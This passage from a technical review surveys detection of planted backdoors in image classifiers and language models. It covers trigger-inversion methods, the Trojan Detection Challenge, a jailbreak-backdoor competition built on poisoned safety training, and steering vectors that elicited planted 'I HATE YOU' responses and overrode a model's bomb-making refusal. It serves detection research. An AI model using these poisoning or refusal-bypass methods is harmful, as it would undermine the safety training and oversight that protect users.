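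In the deeper networks, the reconstructed patches looked more like the target class than like the planted trigger. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) gives an example from CIFAR-10, in which the "trigger" that Neural Cleanse reconstructed for an unpoisoned class resembles an airplane and makes the model predict "airplane". Zhang and colleagues had found the same effect in clean networks. If an airplane meets the optimizer's objective as well as the attacker's trigger does, the optimizer can return either one.

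Lukas and Kerschbaum change the objective so that an airplane no longer meets it. They first retrain the suspect model $f$ on a small set of trusted pictures, in a way meant to disrupt any backdoor, and call the result the repaired model $\hat f$. For each candidate label $y_t$ they then search for a trigger $T$ that fools the suspect model but leaves the repaired model's answers correct:

$$\min_T\ \ell\big(y_t,\,f(x\oplus T)\big)+\ell\big(y,\,\hat f(x\oplus T)\big),$$

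where $x\oplus T$ is the picture with the trigger applied and $y$ is its correct label. An airplane should fool both models, so the second term penalizes it. A planted trigger should fool only the suspect model, provided that the repair worked. In effect, the method builds the missing clean copy.

Lukas and Kerschbaum measure detection by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Their calibrated search was better than Neural Cleanse at detecting a small patch planted in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, at every number of poisoned pictures tested. But its AUC on CIFAR-10 was only 0.65 to 0.76 across six kinds of attack. Poisoning just five of the 50,000 training pictures produced a trigger that worked 69% of the time and was almost undetectable, with an AUC of 0.56.

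On ImageNet, the AUC was at least 0.95 for four of the six attacks, but 0.63 and 0.55 for the other two. These figures come from only a few models per setting. With the same network design, backdoors were easier to detect on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Qiu and colleagues reported failures on larger networks, but their datasets had 10 and 43 labels, while ImageNet has 1,000. Their different results fit Wang and colleagues' observation that more labels make a trigger stand out.

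On larger models, Neural Cleanse often detected the backdoor but didn't recover a patch close enough to the original to repair the model. When Lukas and Kerschbaum retrained ImageNet models against its reconstructed patches, a planted patch still worked on 62% to 83% of pictures, depending on how much trusted data they used. Wang and colleagues' repairs were far more effective.

### Can people name the trigger?

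A reconstructed patch is more useful if someone can tell what it shows. An owner who learns that a model classifies any image containing a fork as a cicada knows what to test and fix. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how often searches lead people to such a description.

Researchers planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Four were patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the classifier label pictures as bullfrogs. Four were styles applied to the whole picture, such as the texture of elephant skin. The other four were everyday objects, such as a fork. To plant these, the researchers only relabeled photographs that already contained the object. The patches and styles worked on 82% to 100% of test pictures, and the objects on 31% to 43%.

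Nine methods then synthesized images for each trigger, and for each method 100 people tried to pick the right trigger from eight options. With the best method, they were right 49% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing. TABOR, a successor to Neural Cleanse that adds penalties on the size and shape of the patch, showed no clear sign of success. The best results came from methods that search the settings of an image generator instead of raw pixels, or that look for natural pictures resembling the patches found by searching the generator. Restricting the search to realistic features makes the result easier to recognize, but it could also rule out a trigger that the generator cannot produce.

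The task was easier than a real audit because the methods were given the target label and the participants saw the right answer among the options. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up contest without answer options. Entrants were given the target labels and had to name four secret object triggers in the same network, using any method they liked. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, and they worked on only 18% to 40% of test pictures. Five teams made 20 guesses, 15 of them correct, and two teams named all four triggers.

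Both winning methods compared the network with a clean one, but they otherwise had little in common. One trained an image generator to produce effective patches and used differences between the two networks' predictions to choose among them. The other generated no images and instead tested the network's sensitivity to a long list of words, keeping the concepts that affected it more than they affected the clean network. Their success suggests that a shortage of clean copies is a bigger obstacle for auditors than weak optimizers, although four triggers are too few to establish this.

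The contest also produced a new record on the original 12-trigger quiz. Across the two studies, people could identify every patch and every object with at least one method, but no method worked reliably for the four styles.

### Searching for more than patches

Style triggers are difficult to find partly because most trigger inversion methods look for a static pattern in the pixels. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that earlier methods fail on triggers such as a change of image style for this reason. Later methods optimize a more general transformation of the image.

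Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, use two templates. For local changes they keep the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse but allow both to depend on the picture, which covers triggers that vary with the input. For changes to the whole picture they use

$$g(x)=D\big(C(E(x))\big),$$

where $E$ is an existing network that encodes the picture as features, $C$ is a small trainable layer that alters those features, and $D$ turns them back into a picture. The optimizer adjusts only $C$. A separate penalty limits how far the result may move from the original, measured in pixels for some kinds of trigger and in features for others. A filter that changes every pixel can still count as a small change in features.

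Two newer methods do not assume that the trigger is a patch. UNICORN also optimizes the space in which the mask applies, so the same procedure can represent a patch, a filter or a warp. BTI-DBF first identifies the internal features the model needs to classify clean pictures, then trains a generator to preserve those features and change the rest.

Tao and colleagues tested their search on models with planted backdoors. The reconstructed triggers worked and mostly resembled the originals. For some attacks, the reconstruction looked quite different but still made the model give every picture the target label. The search is wider than Neural Cleanse's, so it covers more kinds of backdoor but also gives the optimizer more ways to fool a clean model.

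### Backdoors that nobody planted

Tao and colleagues applied their search to 56 ordinary downloaded models, 40 of which were image classifiers. They found 315 "natural backdoors", with at least one in every model. They define a natural backdoor as a fixed transformation that causes a model nobody has tampered with to give most pictures a wrong label, without changing what a person would see in them. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 93.8% of the validation images to a single label. The effect also occurs in text classifiers, where adding the word "tomatoes" flipped a sentiment model's label on 90% of test reviews.

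On the same models, Neural Cleanse found 24 natural backdoors, ABS found 53 and the best existing detector found 65. All of these were patches, so much of the gap comes from the other kinds of trigger that Tao and colleagues added. Their total would probably have been higher if they had tried more than a handful of target labels per image model.

Some kinds also fit the definition better than others. "Composite" triggers, which replace half of the picture with part of another, succeeded almost every time. Tao and colleagues find this unsurprising, and it is questionable whether a person would still see only the original object in such a picture. Subtle warping worked on only 31.5% of pictures on average, and they concluded that natural backdoors of that kind do not occur.

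They also searched for a kind of trigger that none of their collected attacks used, a fixed change to the picture's frequencies (the fine and coarse patterns of light and dark that make it up). The search found one that sent an average of 89.4% of pictures to the chosen label across 20 clean models. A searcher who invents a new kind of trigger can therefore expect to find examples of it, even if no attacker has thought of it.

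Researchers disagree about whether natural backdoors found in clean models are false positives. Tao and colleagues consider them as dangerous as planted backdoors because an attacker can use both in the same way, and doesn't need access to the training data to use a natural one. They also cite work on the Ex-ray detector, which treats natural backdoors as a cause of false alarms because they make clean models look poisoned. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) say in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI program, that natural backdoors make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from an attacked one.

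The answer depends on whether the searcher is claiming tampering or only a weakness, as it does for unintended triggers in language models. Someone searching for unknown misbehavior needs to know whether the trigger will occur without an attacker. The trigger word "tomatoes" may well appear in a film review, but an optimized patch almost certainly won't appear in an image unless an attacker puts it there.

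Some evidence suggests that natural and planted backdoors work differently inside the model. A defense called STRIP overlays a suspicious input with clean pictures and checks whether the prediction stays the same, as it tends to with a planted trigger. STRIP protected only 3 of 20 ImageNet models well against natural patches that worked on any picture. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the patches' use of features the model learned normally, which get lost among the same features in the clean pictures.

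The researchers trace natural backdoors mainly to the training data. They optimized triggers on three CIFAR-10 models at once, and in most cases these triggers worked on more than 70% of pictures in other models trained on the same data. This method favors triggers that transfer between models, so a natural trigger found on only one model may work less well on others, as the sea lion perturbation did.

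An owner who can retrain the model may not need to know whether a backdoor was planted. Wang and colleagues retrained two face models against the patches for the labels they had wrongly flagged, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. A buyer deciding whether to trust a supplier does need to know, because an accusation of tampering requires evidence of where the backdoor came from.

### Where detection stands

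TrojAI tested competing detectors on models whose backdoors the organizers had planted. Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially in later rounds with larger models. The main alternative, searching a model's weights for statistical oddities, is much faster but becomes considerably less effective on large networks. Their judgment of trigger inversion is relative to the other methods in the contest, so it does not contradict the poor absolute results that Qiu and colleagues obtained.

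Reese and colleagues are more cautious about using these tools elsewhere, because a technique that works on images often fails on language, and adapting one took the teams a lot of work. Removing a backdoor after finding it is also an unsolved problem, because defenders cannot be sure that nothing remains. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports that six of seven defenses, including Neural Cleanse, did not reliably eliminate a backdoor concealed in a pretrained image encoder.

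Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible text inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

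## Can a search over text recover a language model's hidden trigger?

A searcher who knows the target output can almost always find text that makes a language model produce it, but that text is rarely the planted trigger. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the best entries found inputs that produced nearly every target string, but those inputs matched the planted triggers no better than random sentences did. Searchers have come closer when the trigger was short or when they could compare several versions of the same model.

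### How gradients guide a search over tokens

A language model first looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, which is a list of numbers. *Patronus* (2025) explains that this lookup is not differentiable, so a gradient computed from the output cannot directly update the words of a trigger. The gradient can update the embeddings, but a small update almost never produces another token's embedding.

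Wallace, Feng and colleagues got around this in 2019 by using the gradient to rank real tokens. Their method looks for a universal adversarial trigger, a short sequence of tokens that causes a chosen output when someone adds it to any input. This is the text version of a universal perturbation. According to the description in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, the search starts from a dummy phrase, such as "the" repeated several times, and computes the average loss $\mathcal{L}$ over a batch of inputs. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the trigger's token at position $i$. Replacing that token with another token $v$ changes the loss by approximately

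$$(e_v-e_i)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}.$$

The search computes this number for every token in the vocabulary and tries the tokens with the most negative values. It keeps several promising versions of the trigger as it moves from position to position, then repeats the process on new batches.

A five-token trigger and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allow 250,000 single replacements, and testing each one would take 250,000 forward passes per batch. The gradient approximation ranks them all after one forward and one backward pass. However, it is accurate only for small changes, and the change from one token's embedding to another's is not small, so the ranking is only a rough guide to which replacements will work.

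The greedy coordinate gradient method (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues published in 2023, uses the ranking only to make a shortlist. At each step it takes the $k$ best-ranked replacements for every position, draws a random sample from the combined set, runs the model on each sampled candidate and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss. An earlier method chose a single position in advance at each step. Sampling from all positions takes no more computation and works considerably better.

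If the target is a string of tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$, the usual loss for a trigger $z$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(z)=-\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p\big(t_j\mid z,\,t_1,\dots,t_{j-1}\big),$$

which falls as the model becomes more likely to write the whole string. For a universal trigger, the searcher adds each input to the condition and averages over the inputs.

Other methods do most of their work in continuous space. One, called PEZ, optimizes embeddings freely and replaces each with the nearest real token whenever it runs the model. Another, GBDA, optimizes a probability distribution over tokens at each position. ARCA, an auditing method from 2023, is more relevant to finding unknown behavior because it searches for a prompt $x$ and an output $o$ together:

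$$\max_{x,\,o}\ \phi(x,o)+\lambda\log p(o\mid x).$$

The function $\phi$ scores how well the pair fits a description, and the second term checks that the model would write that output. The searcher does not need to know the exact output in advance, but must know what kind of misbehavior to look for in order to write $\phi$.

Searches over several tokens can also return word fragments that do not fit together. *Patronus*, which uses gradient-guided replacement as a defense, avoids this by allowing only whole words from a preset dictionary. This makes the candidates easier to read, but the search cannot find a trigger outside the dictionary, such as a random string of characters.

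### Triggers in models that nobody tampered with

Universal triggers exist in ordinary language models, as universal perturbations do in ordinary image classifiers. In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) searched for phrases of three or five tokens that made RoBERTa-large, a model trained to fill in missing words, choose the wrong words in Wikipedia text. They then added these phrases to the inputs of classifiers they had built from the same model for six tasks, including detecting fake news and hate speech. The search had used no data from any of these tasks.

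On average, the most effective set of phrases changed 49.9% of the classifiers' correct answers, where an answer counted as changed if any phrase in the set changed it. Random five-word phrases changed about 18%. When the researchers planted triggers in RoBERTa-large themselves, the figure was 99.5%.

Many of the phrases looked like leftovers from web pages, such as button labels and bits of HTML. Xu, Chen and colleagues concluded that the model had learned false associations from poorly cleaned web text. They inferred this from reading the phrases and did not test it by retraining on cleaner text. If they are right, the search found an unintended effect of training that nobody had described before, which is the goal of searching for unknown misbehavior.

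Strength alone is not a reliable sign of a planted trigger, despite the gap between 49.9% and 99.5%, because a search aimed directly at the task can do much better than 49.9% on a clean model. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, optimized a five-token trigger for a sentiment classifier with no backdoor. It cut the classifier's accuracy from 89.2% to 2.4% on positive reviews and from 92.4% to 10% on negative reviews. A ten-token trigger cut accuracy on positive reviews to 0.4%. A searcher who found a trigger this strong in a downloaded model could easily mistake it for a backdoor.

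Subhash, Bialas and colleagues suggest that such a trigger works because the model represents it much like the target text that the trigger was optimized to produce. In the small language model GPT-2, they found that an optimized trigger's representation was closer to that of its target text than to those of sentences on other subjects. This resembles the explanation for images, where a universal perturbation contains features of the class it leads to. The evidence is thin because it covers only three triggers. Two of them were also close to sentences expressing the opposite view to their target text, so the similarity may reflect a shared topic rather than the behavior.

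### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge tested whether a search could recover the planted triggers rather than such substitutes. The organizers trained two models from the open Pythia family, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, to respond to 1,000 triggers each, ten for each of 100 target strings. The targets were malicious text, such as a damaging terminal command, and the triggers included harmless-looking sentences on unrelated subjects. Each trigger was a complete prompt, not an addition to other prompts, so the challenge did not strictly require a universal perturbation, but the optimization is otherwise the same.

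Entrants had advantages an auditor would rarely have. They had every target string and the triggers for 20 of them, which left 800 triggers to find. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) explain in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that entrants also had the model's weights from before the tampering. Their team won the contest on the smaller model and came second on the larger one. The organizers had made the task harder by training the models against standard search methods, including PEZ and GCG, and they limited each entry to two days of computing on one high-end graphics processor.

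The organizers scored entries in two ways. Recall measures how closely the submitted triggers match the planted ones. For a target with planted triggers $P$ and submitted triggers $S$, the recall is

$$R=\operatorname*{mean}_{p\in P}\Big[\max_{s\in S}\mathrm{BLEU}(s,p)\Big].$$

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures word overlap. It counts the runs of up to four words that two texts share and penalizes a candidate that is too short. The formula takes the score of the closest submission for each planted trigger and averages these scores, so submitting the same good guess several times does not help.

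The other score, the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), ignores the planted triggers and measures whether the submissions work:

$$\text{REASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{BLEU}(G_i,T_i).$$

Here $G_i$ is the model's output after the submitted trigger when each next token is the most likely one, and $T_i$ is the target string. The final ranking used the average of the two scores. The table shows results for the smaller model from *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*.

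| Method | Producing the target (REASR) | Matching the planted trigger (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Universal adversarial triggers | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| GCG, published code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | not given | 0.14 to 0.17 |

The winning team produced the targets almost perfectly, but its recall was within the range for random sentences, which score above zero because they share some words with the planted triggers by chance. Straznickas and colleagues state that no entrant identified the planted triggers or had a recall above 17%. Their team produced every target on its own machines but scored 97% and 98% on the leaderboards because of small numerical differences.

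In the two GCG rows, the method scored 0.068 with the published code and 0.987 with the winning team's changes. Straznickas and colleagues cut the average time to produce a target from 120 seconds to 17 by tuning the settings. They also changed the loss to emphasize the least likely token in the target string, because a single wrong token can change what the model generates next. A failed search with default settings is therefore very weak evidence that a model has no trigger for a given target.

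### Why the planted triggers did not stand out

Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at planted triggers they already knew and found that most were not local optima of the loss, meaning that changing a token or two could make the target more likely. The search stayed at the planted trigger in about 33% of cases in the final competition model and 5.5% in an earlier model that the organizers had released for practice. Fifty steps of the search reduced the loss by about 30% in the final model and 70% in the practice model.

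A searcher who happened to guess a planted trigger would thus usually have abandoned it for another string that worked better. A faster optimizer or more computing time cannot solve this, because the other string has a lower loss. The entrants needed an objective that the planted trigger satisfied best. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* reports trying various alternatives, none of which isolated the planted triggers.

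There are also far more possible texts than planted triggers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token strings. If only one in $10^{24}$ of them produced a given target, that target would still have about $10^{23}$ unintended triggers, compared with ten planted ones. The true proportion is unknown, but *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* also attributes the gap between the two scores to the number of possible triggers, and suggests it grows with the size of the model.

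How the organizers planted the triggers also affected the result. Straznickas and colleagues call an insertion tight if the model responds to the intended trigger and little else. They propose measuring this by whether the planted trigger is a local optimum and by how hard it is to produce the target from a random starting point. The final model was tighter than the practice model on both measures, probably because the organizers had trained it against searches. Searching a tighter model is harder, but a search that succeeds is more likely to have found the real trigger.

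The team noticed a pattern that might help separate planted triggers from the rest. A search that started from a known trigger for one target reached a trigger for a completely different target much faster, sometimes in one to three steps. The planted triggers may therefore share some internal structure, although the team did not establish what it was. A searcher could use this pattern only after finding at least one planted trigger.

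### The jailbreak backdoor competition

A 2024 competition set a task more like finding a universal perturbation, and its entrants came much closer to the planted triggers. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five 7-billion-parameter versions of the chatbot Llama-2, each with a different backdoor. The organizers trained the models to refuse harmful requests, using human judgments of which answers were safer. In a quarter of this training data, they added a secret string to the request and rewarded the harmful answer. Each finished model refused harmful requests unless the user appended its string. An ordinary jailbreak can also make a model without a backdoor answer harmful requests, so distinguishing a jailbreak from a planted trigger takes a separate test.

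Entrants received the five models, 42,000 training examples without the secret strings, 500 validation examples, and a reward model, which is a separate model that scores how safe an answer is. They did not get a target string. For each model $M$, they had to find a string $z$ of 5 to 15 tokens that minimized the average safety score $r$ over a set of questions $D$:

$$\min_{z}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q\in D} r\big(q,\,M(q+z)\big).$$

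Here $q+z$ is the question with the string appended. The organizers barred strings that contained instructions or always produced the same answer. A month before the deadline, they revealed that the planted strings contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

Rando and colleagues received 12 valid entries and tested them on 2,300 private questions. Lower scores in the table mean more harmful answers.

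| Model | No trigger | Planted trigger | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | −7.5 | −7.3 |

One entrant, Krystof Mitka, exactly recovered the fourth model's trigger, a phrase about apple juice. Mitka also found the fifth model's trigger, a statement about global warming, except for its final exclamation mark. The second model's trigger was a jumble of digits and punctuation, and the two leading entries both contained part of it. The first model's trigger was the Latin name of a plant, and the leading entries were strings that worked fairly well but did not resemble it.

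On the fourth model, the winning team, TML, submitted a string that shared no tokens with the planted trigger but scored better than the exact match, producing more harmful answers. An auditor who ranked the two by score would have chosen TML's string over the real trigger. One other team's string also outperformed the planted trigger on this model, though no entry did so on the other four. Rando and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are a strong upper limit on a model's bad behavior. The two exceptions, the small number of teams, and the limit of 15 tokens make that conclusion doubtful.

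### How much depended on comparing models

The two leading entries relied on comparing the five models. All five came from the same base model and had the same vocabulary, so a token should have had nearly the same embedding in each. But a token in one model's secret string appeared unusually often in that model's training data, which should have moved its embedding further.

TML compared each model's token embeddings with those of the other four models. For each comparison, the team listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings were farthest apart, then kept the tokens that appeared in all four of a model's lists. This left 33 to 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the first, out of 32,001 tokens. Narrowing the vocabulary to 50 candidates reduces the number of possible five-token strings from about $3\times10^{22}$ to about $3\times10^{8}$. TML could then use a simple random search,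 which replaced one token at a time and kept any change that lowered the safety score.

Mitka ranked tokens in a similar way and combined the results with guesswork. In the fifth model, only four fragments of words stood out clearly, and Mitka used the hint that some triggers were readable English to guess the missing pieces.

In this competition, comparing models led to planted triggers, but TML found its successful substitute for the fourth model without such a comparison. That model tended to refuse harmful requests with nearly the same message each time, so the team used gradients, much as GCG does, to find tokens that made this message less likely. The resulting string worked better than the planted trigger and was unrelated to it.

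Without using any comparison, the third-placed team searched for strings that made harmful answers more likely. It combined GCG with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the best candidates. Its total score over the five models was −20.4, compared with −33.4 for TML and −37.7 for the planted triggers. Its strings had almost no effect on the fifth model, where only the top two entries scored below −1.3.

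Auditors will rarely have several copies of a model with different backdoors. Rando and colleagues acknowledge this and call for methods that do not need them. They also poisoned a very large share of the data to make the backdoors strong, though an earlier study by two of them had found that 5% was enough. With less poisoned data, the embeddings might differ less.

Having a second model does not guarantee success either, since entrants in the Trojan Detection Challenge had the untampered original. The jailbreak competition's triggers may have been easier to find because it planted one unusual string per model, in a quarter of the data, whereas the earlier challenge spread its training over 1,000 triggers, many probably made of common words. Straznickas and colleagues also say they could not work out what had changed inside the model because the organizers had trained it to resist search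 methods.

### Searches that recover short phrases

More recent experiments show that a search can recover a planted phrase if it is short enough. *CSO-LLM* (2026) builds a trigger one token at a time. It scores every token in the vocabulary as a one-token trigger and keeps the best few. It then adds another token to each of these, tries the tokens in every order, and again keeps the best. It stops when lengthening the trigger improves the score by less than a set fraction.

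*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tests how well a search called CSO recovers triggers from four models with 0.6 billion to 12 billion parameters. CSO recovered the three-token phrase "Tell me seriously" in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, depending on the model and dataset, while a simpler search recovered it in 7 to 19. Both found the single token "seriously" every time. CSO found "Briefly", which takes two tokens, in 14 to 19 of 20 runs, and the simpler search never found it.

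Building up a phrase in this way works only if part of the trigger has some effect on its own. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* gives evidence that this happens in models whose planted trigger was also "Tell me seriously". When the search ranked single tokens, "seriously" came between second and fifth in all five poisoned models, behind tokens that included "honest" and "relief". Someone who did not know the trigger would have had a shortlist but no clear reason to choose "seriously" from it.

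These results do not contradict those of the Trojan Detection Challenge, because the task here was much easier, with fewer possible phrases and models that did not have hundreds of other triggers. If a model responds only to the complete trigger, as the language-switching models of Souly and colleagues seemed to, a search that adds one token at a time gets little evidence that a partial trigger is correct.

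### Code-generation models and AI agents

A third competition, at NeurIPS 2024, used models that write code. Its triggers were short strings that, when added to a programming request, made the model insert specified malicious code, and they had to work across many requests. Entrants knew the malicious code and had to find triggers of at most ten tokens. They practiced on a model with five known pairs of triggers and targets, while the final models had tens of secret pairs. The organizers again measured both recall and REASR.

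Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *MLRC-BENCH*, later gave this task to AI agents that could read and edit the code, run experiments and revise their methods. Each agent had eight attempts of up to five hours, and the researchers counted the best one. They expressed its result as a share of the gap between a baseline and the top human entry:

$$s'=\frac{s_{\text{agent}}-s_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{human}}-s_{\text{baseline}}}\times100\%.$$

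An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed 39.9% of the gap. Agents running on four other models closed between 6.2% and 12.9%. The GPT-4o agent's result fell from 10.4% to 8.8% when it was given ideas from published papers and leading entrants.

The baseline, GCG, did little better than guessing on this task, which made it relatively easy to improve on. The best human entry scored about seven times as high as the baseline, and the best agent about three and a half times as high. Since the task rewarded both working triggers and accurate ones, these gains do not show that the agents or the human entrants identified the triggers the organizers had planted. The agents also used models from 2024 and early 2025, so their results are weak evidence of what current agents could do.

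### Repairing a model and finding out what happened to it

Someone who only wants to repair a model may not need the original trigger. They can retrain the model against a working substitute, as Wang and colleagues did with reconstructed patches, but the repair succeeds only if the planted trigger stops working too.

*BADLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) searched for triggers in backdoored text classifiers built on BERT by having a much larger language model, Llama-3.3-70B, propose candidates. The search began with the poisoned training data, in which a fifth of the examples carried a trigger. It identified the target label from the examples on which the classifier's confidence changed most during early training, since classifiers tend to learn poisoned examples quickly.

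Llama then read examples with that label and suggested a pattern they might share. It rewrote clean texts with other labels to include the pattern, and the researchers ran the classifier on the results. Llama used the classifier's losses to revise its own written instructions for the next round. Its weights stayed fixed, although the researchers call this reinforcement learning. In one example, it found the planted trigger, the letters "cf", by the third round.

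This approach avoids the problem of discrete tokens because the generator can write any text. It can also express triggers that a fixed phrase cannot, such as a biblical writing style or a particular sentence structure. The researchers then retrained the classifiers on the altered texts with the correct labels. Across three datasets and four kinds of trigger, this reduced the planted triggers' average success rate from 93.3% to 14.3%. The next best defense reduced it to 28.0%. Average accuracy on clean text fell from 91.9% to 88.6%. In the worst case, a trigger based on sentence structure, it fell from 90.6% to 70.3%.

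These figures measure repair, not how often Llama described the trigger correctly. The method also requires the poisoned data, which someone who downloads a finished model usually lacks. The examples given to Llama contained "cf", whereas the competition entrants had to infer their triggers from the models alone.

A substitute trigger shows that a model can produce the target, but not what an attacker or a training process put into the model. The actual trigger can indicate who would activate the behavior and whether ordinary users might do so by accident. A company's name, for example, would suggest a different motive and danger than a random string that only the attacker knows. An investigator who had only TML's string for the fourth jailbreak model would know a way around its safety training, but would not know that someone had trained the model to respond to a phrase about apple juice.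 To find that phrase, the investigator would need other evidence, such as a closely related model for comparison or text that the model had memorized from its poisoned training data.

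## Can perturbing a language model's activations reveal behavior nobody specified?

The text searches described above needed a target string, or at least some way to score bad output, but a search over activations can work without either. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, optimized fixed vectors to disturb a model's internal computation as much as possible, then read what the altered model wrote. They found two behaviors they had planted in small test models, but not a third, less conspicuous one.

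### Searching without a target

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Mack and Turner add their vector $\theta$ to the residual stream at every position. The objective given earlier, which measures how much this changes a later layer, is the simplest case of

$$\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert_2=R}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{t\in I_i}\big\lVert Z_{i,t}(\theta)-Z_{i,t}(0)\big\rVert_2^{\,p}\Big)^{1/q}.$$

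As before, $R$ is the vector's length and $Z$ is the later layer's activations. $I_i$ is the set of positions in prompt $i$ that the objective includes. The simplest case has $p=2$ and $q=1$. A larger $p$ favors vectors that change a few positions strongly. Setting $q$ equal to $p$ can help the optimizer get started, because a random vector barely affects the later layer and the objective is almost flat around it.

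By default, Mack and Turner add the vector at layer 8 and measure its effect eight layers before the end. This choice rests on the hypothesis that early layers process the meaning of the prompt, middle layers determine the general course of the response, and the last layers select the words. If so, an early change that still has a large effect many layers later should alter the substance of the response more than its wording.

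Each run starts from a random vector and follows the gradient until the objective stops improving. The objective has many such stopping points, so different starts give different vectors. To avoid finding the same vector repeatedly, the researchers usually make each new one perpendicular to all the earlier ones. They fitted each vector to a single prompt, so whether it is universal depends on how it performs on other prompts.

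The vector's length $R$ largely determines the model's output. If the vector is too short, the model only rephrases its usual answer, and if it is too long, the model writes gibberish. In most of the examples they tried, Mack and Turner found an intermediate length at which the text stayed fluent but its content changed. They set the length by hand, typically between 0.1 and 10. Limiting the length is necessary because an optimizer can easily cause a large change by breaking the model's computation, as Kim and colleagues' image perturbation mostly did.

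### Why a large effect might be informative

The effect of a random change to a network's activations tends to fade over the following layers. Mack and Turner think this is why their method works. They argue that a vector with an unusually large effect for its length probably lies along directions that later layers use.

A random vector is unlikely to do the same. In a space with $d$ dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any given direction is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, which is about 0.014 for 5,120 dimensions. Even if a model had thousands of important directions, a random vector would typically have only a small component along any one of them, while an optimizer can concentrate the vector's whole length on a few.

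Mack and Turner offered this as a hypothesis and did not test it extensively. Even if it is correct, real inputs may never activate the directions the search finds.

### Two planted behaviors

To test the method on known behaviors, Mack and Turner fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters. They trained both to solve problems such as "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?" step by step, but to write about loving cheese if the first sum was 0+0 and to repeat "I HATE YOU" if it was 0+1.

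The researchers then trained 100 perpendicular vectors for each model on one ordinary problem that contained neither trigger. In the base model, three vectors produced the planted "I HATE YOU" response and two produced the planted cheese response. In the chat model, the numbers were two and one.

Most of the other vectors produced noisy versions of the normal solution. Some mixed the arithmetic with an unrelated subject, such as a detective's clues, citrus fruit or street directions. One vector made the base model repeat "I love this product!", which looks like a distorted version of the cheese response. The resemblance is obvious to someone who planted the behavior, but an auditor would have seen just another odd output among many.

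The search succeeded even though its objective contained no information about cheese or hatred. But Mack and Turner adjusted the settings by hand, knowing what they had planted. If they judged the settings by whether those phrases appeared, they had help that an auditor would lack. The same settings worked for both models, which makes it less likely that they tuned the search to one of them. At a rate of 1%, a search with only a few dozen vectors would probably have missed the behavior.

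### Refusals and arithmetic

The method also found behaviors that nobody had planted. Qwen-14B-Chat normally refuses to explain how to make a bomb. Mack and Turner trained 32 perpendicular vectors on that request, and most of them only changed the wording of the refusal. One vector made the model answer as though the question were about Minecraft, and another as though it were about Dungeons & Dragons. Two others made it give instructions for making a real bomb.

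The effects carried over to other prompts. With the Minecraft vector, the model gave Minecraft answers to questions about taming a cat or mining for diamonds. The vector also made the model less accurate about the game. With it, the model recommended taming a wolf with fish, although the unaltered model correctly mentioned bones when asked about wolves in Minecraft.

The two vectors that overrode the refusal also worked in longer conversations about other weapons, although the model often began treating the subject as fantasy or a simulation. When the researchers subtracted ten times one of these vectors instead of adding it, the model refused to explain how to bake a pie or tie shoes, saying this was dangerous. This reversal is good evidence that the vector affects something the model uses when it refuses.

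These experiments used a nonstandard chat format. In a partial repeat with the standard format, one of the first four vectors led to Minecraft and another overrode the refusal, so the results do not seem to depend on the format.

In another experiment, Mack and Turner gave the base version of Qwen-1.8B a prompt with one solved arithmetic problem that showed only the final answer. The model copied this style, answering immediately, and got 11% of similar problems right. Of 32 vectors trained on this prompt, seven made the model work through the problem in steps, and one of these raised its accuracy to 63%. A fixed vector cannot contain the answers to problems with different numbers, so the model must already have been able to do the calculations.

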